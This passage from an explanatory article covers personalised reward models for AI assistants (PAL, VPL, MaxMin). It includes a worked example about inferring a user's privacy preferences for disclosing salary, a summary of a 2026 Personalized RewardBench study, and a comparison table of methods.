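Here f(x, y) is a short list of component scores shared by all users, and w_u is the user's list of weights. The user's reward is the weighted sum of the components. Developers learn f from many people's choices, so a new user only has to give enough answers to estimate the weights. PAL, a method from 2024, combines shared components in roughly this way. Variational preference learning (VPL), also from 2024, uses a person's choices to infer a hidden variable that the reward model takes as an input.

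Suppose there are two components, completeness and discretion. Letter A scores 2 for completeness and 0 for discretion, and letter B scores the reverse. The 80% group weights completeness at 0.5 and discretion at 1.6, which puts B ahead by 2.2. The 20% group swaps these weights, which puts A ahead by the same amount. These gaps reproduce the 90% reliability in the original example.

A new user hasn't said anything about salaries but has made two other decisions. They gave a restaurant their phone number, which scores 1 for completeness, while refusing would have scored 1 for discretion. They also told a letting agent their income range, a choice with the same component scores as the two letters. People in the 20% group would give the phone number 75% of the time and the income range 90% of the time, compared with 25% and 10% for everyone else.

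| Known decisions | Chance that the user is in the 20% group | Average weights: completeness, discretion | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.72, 1.38 | −1.32 |
| Phone number | 43% | 0.97, 1.13 | −0.31 |
| Phone number and income range | 87% | 1.46, 0.64 | +1.63 |

After two answers, the reward favours stating the salary. Real methods allow many more than two positions but update their estimates in a similar way.

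The accuracy of the inference depends on the components. This example assumes that people who share their phone number also tend to share their salary. Westin's types relied on a similar general attitude to privacy and did not produce useful predictions. Someone who is relaxed about phone numbers and strict about money would look average here. A separate component for money would represent this person better, but the assistant would then need answers about money to set that component's weight. Learning the components also requires several choices from each of many people, with a record of who made each choice.

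### A recent test of personalised rewards

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognise the answer that suits a particular user. It used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and each with a list of what that user wanted to know. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the list and one that avoided it. The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. VPL scored 58% to 67% and PAL 49% to 51%, compared with 58% to 61% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

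These figures are weak evidence of how well PAL and VPL personalise. Both methods normally learn from several choices per person, but the dataset has one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt them. In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user, so the 76% can't come from knowing the user. Ma and colleagues attribute it to an overlap between what individuals want and what people generally like. Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, which may have given the models another clue.

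In a further experiment, reward models were less accurate when given up to ten of the user's past questions than when given no history. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without history. For the landlord's letter, a short note that the user avoids giving exact figures may therefore work better than the user's old emails.

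### Knowing whose reward to use

The next table compares the methods on the 80/20 example when the assistant can write only the two letters. MaxMin's result assumes that each group scores its less preferred letter at 0. The last row shows the earlier case where the assistant asks each user one question about sharing their salary.

| Method | Letters that withhold the salary | People who get the letter they want |
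|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward, β = 0.2 | 99.5% | 80% |
| MaxMin | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated set, chosen at random | 74% | 64% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 74% | 64% |
| One answer from each user | 74% | 90% |

The last three rows have the same mix of letters, but asking the user works better because the letters that state the salary go mostly to people who want it stated. Even when a set of rewards preserves the minority's view perfectly, an assistant that has to guess who holds that view can still serve those people badly.

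Choosing from a larger set of rewards takes more information. With eight rewards, even users who never make mistakes would need to answer at least three yes-or-no questions to identify theirs. The rewards are also unlabeled, so someone has to work out how they differ before an assistant can ask sensible questions. Groups learned with MaxMin are unlabeled too, and Chakraborty and colleagues assigned new users to a group based on the users' own choices.

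The main experiments behind these methods used film reviews, favourite colours, answer styles and general chatbot conversations rather than privacy judgments, so it is unclear how well the methods would represent people's privacy preferences.

Suitable data already exist. PrivacyAlign's six pairs per person are probably too few to estimate individual rewards, but *CIDER* has about 88 answers per person, and the smart-speaker survey used to test ARIEL has 70. Researchers could hide some of each person's scenarios, estimate the person's weights from the rest, and predict the hidden answers. They should compare these predictions with the majority's answer and with the predictions of a language model given the same history, and report the results separately for people who often disagree with the majority.
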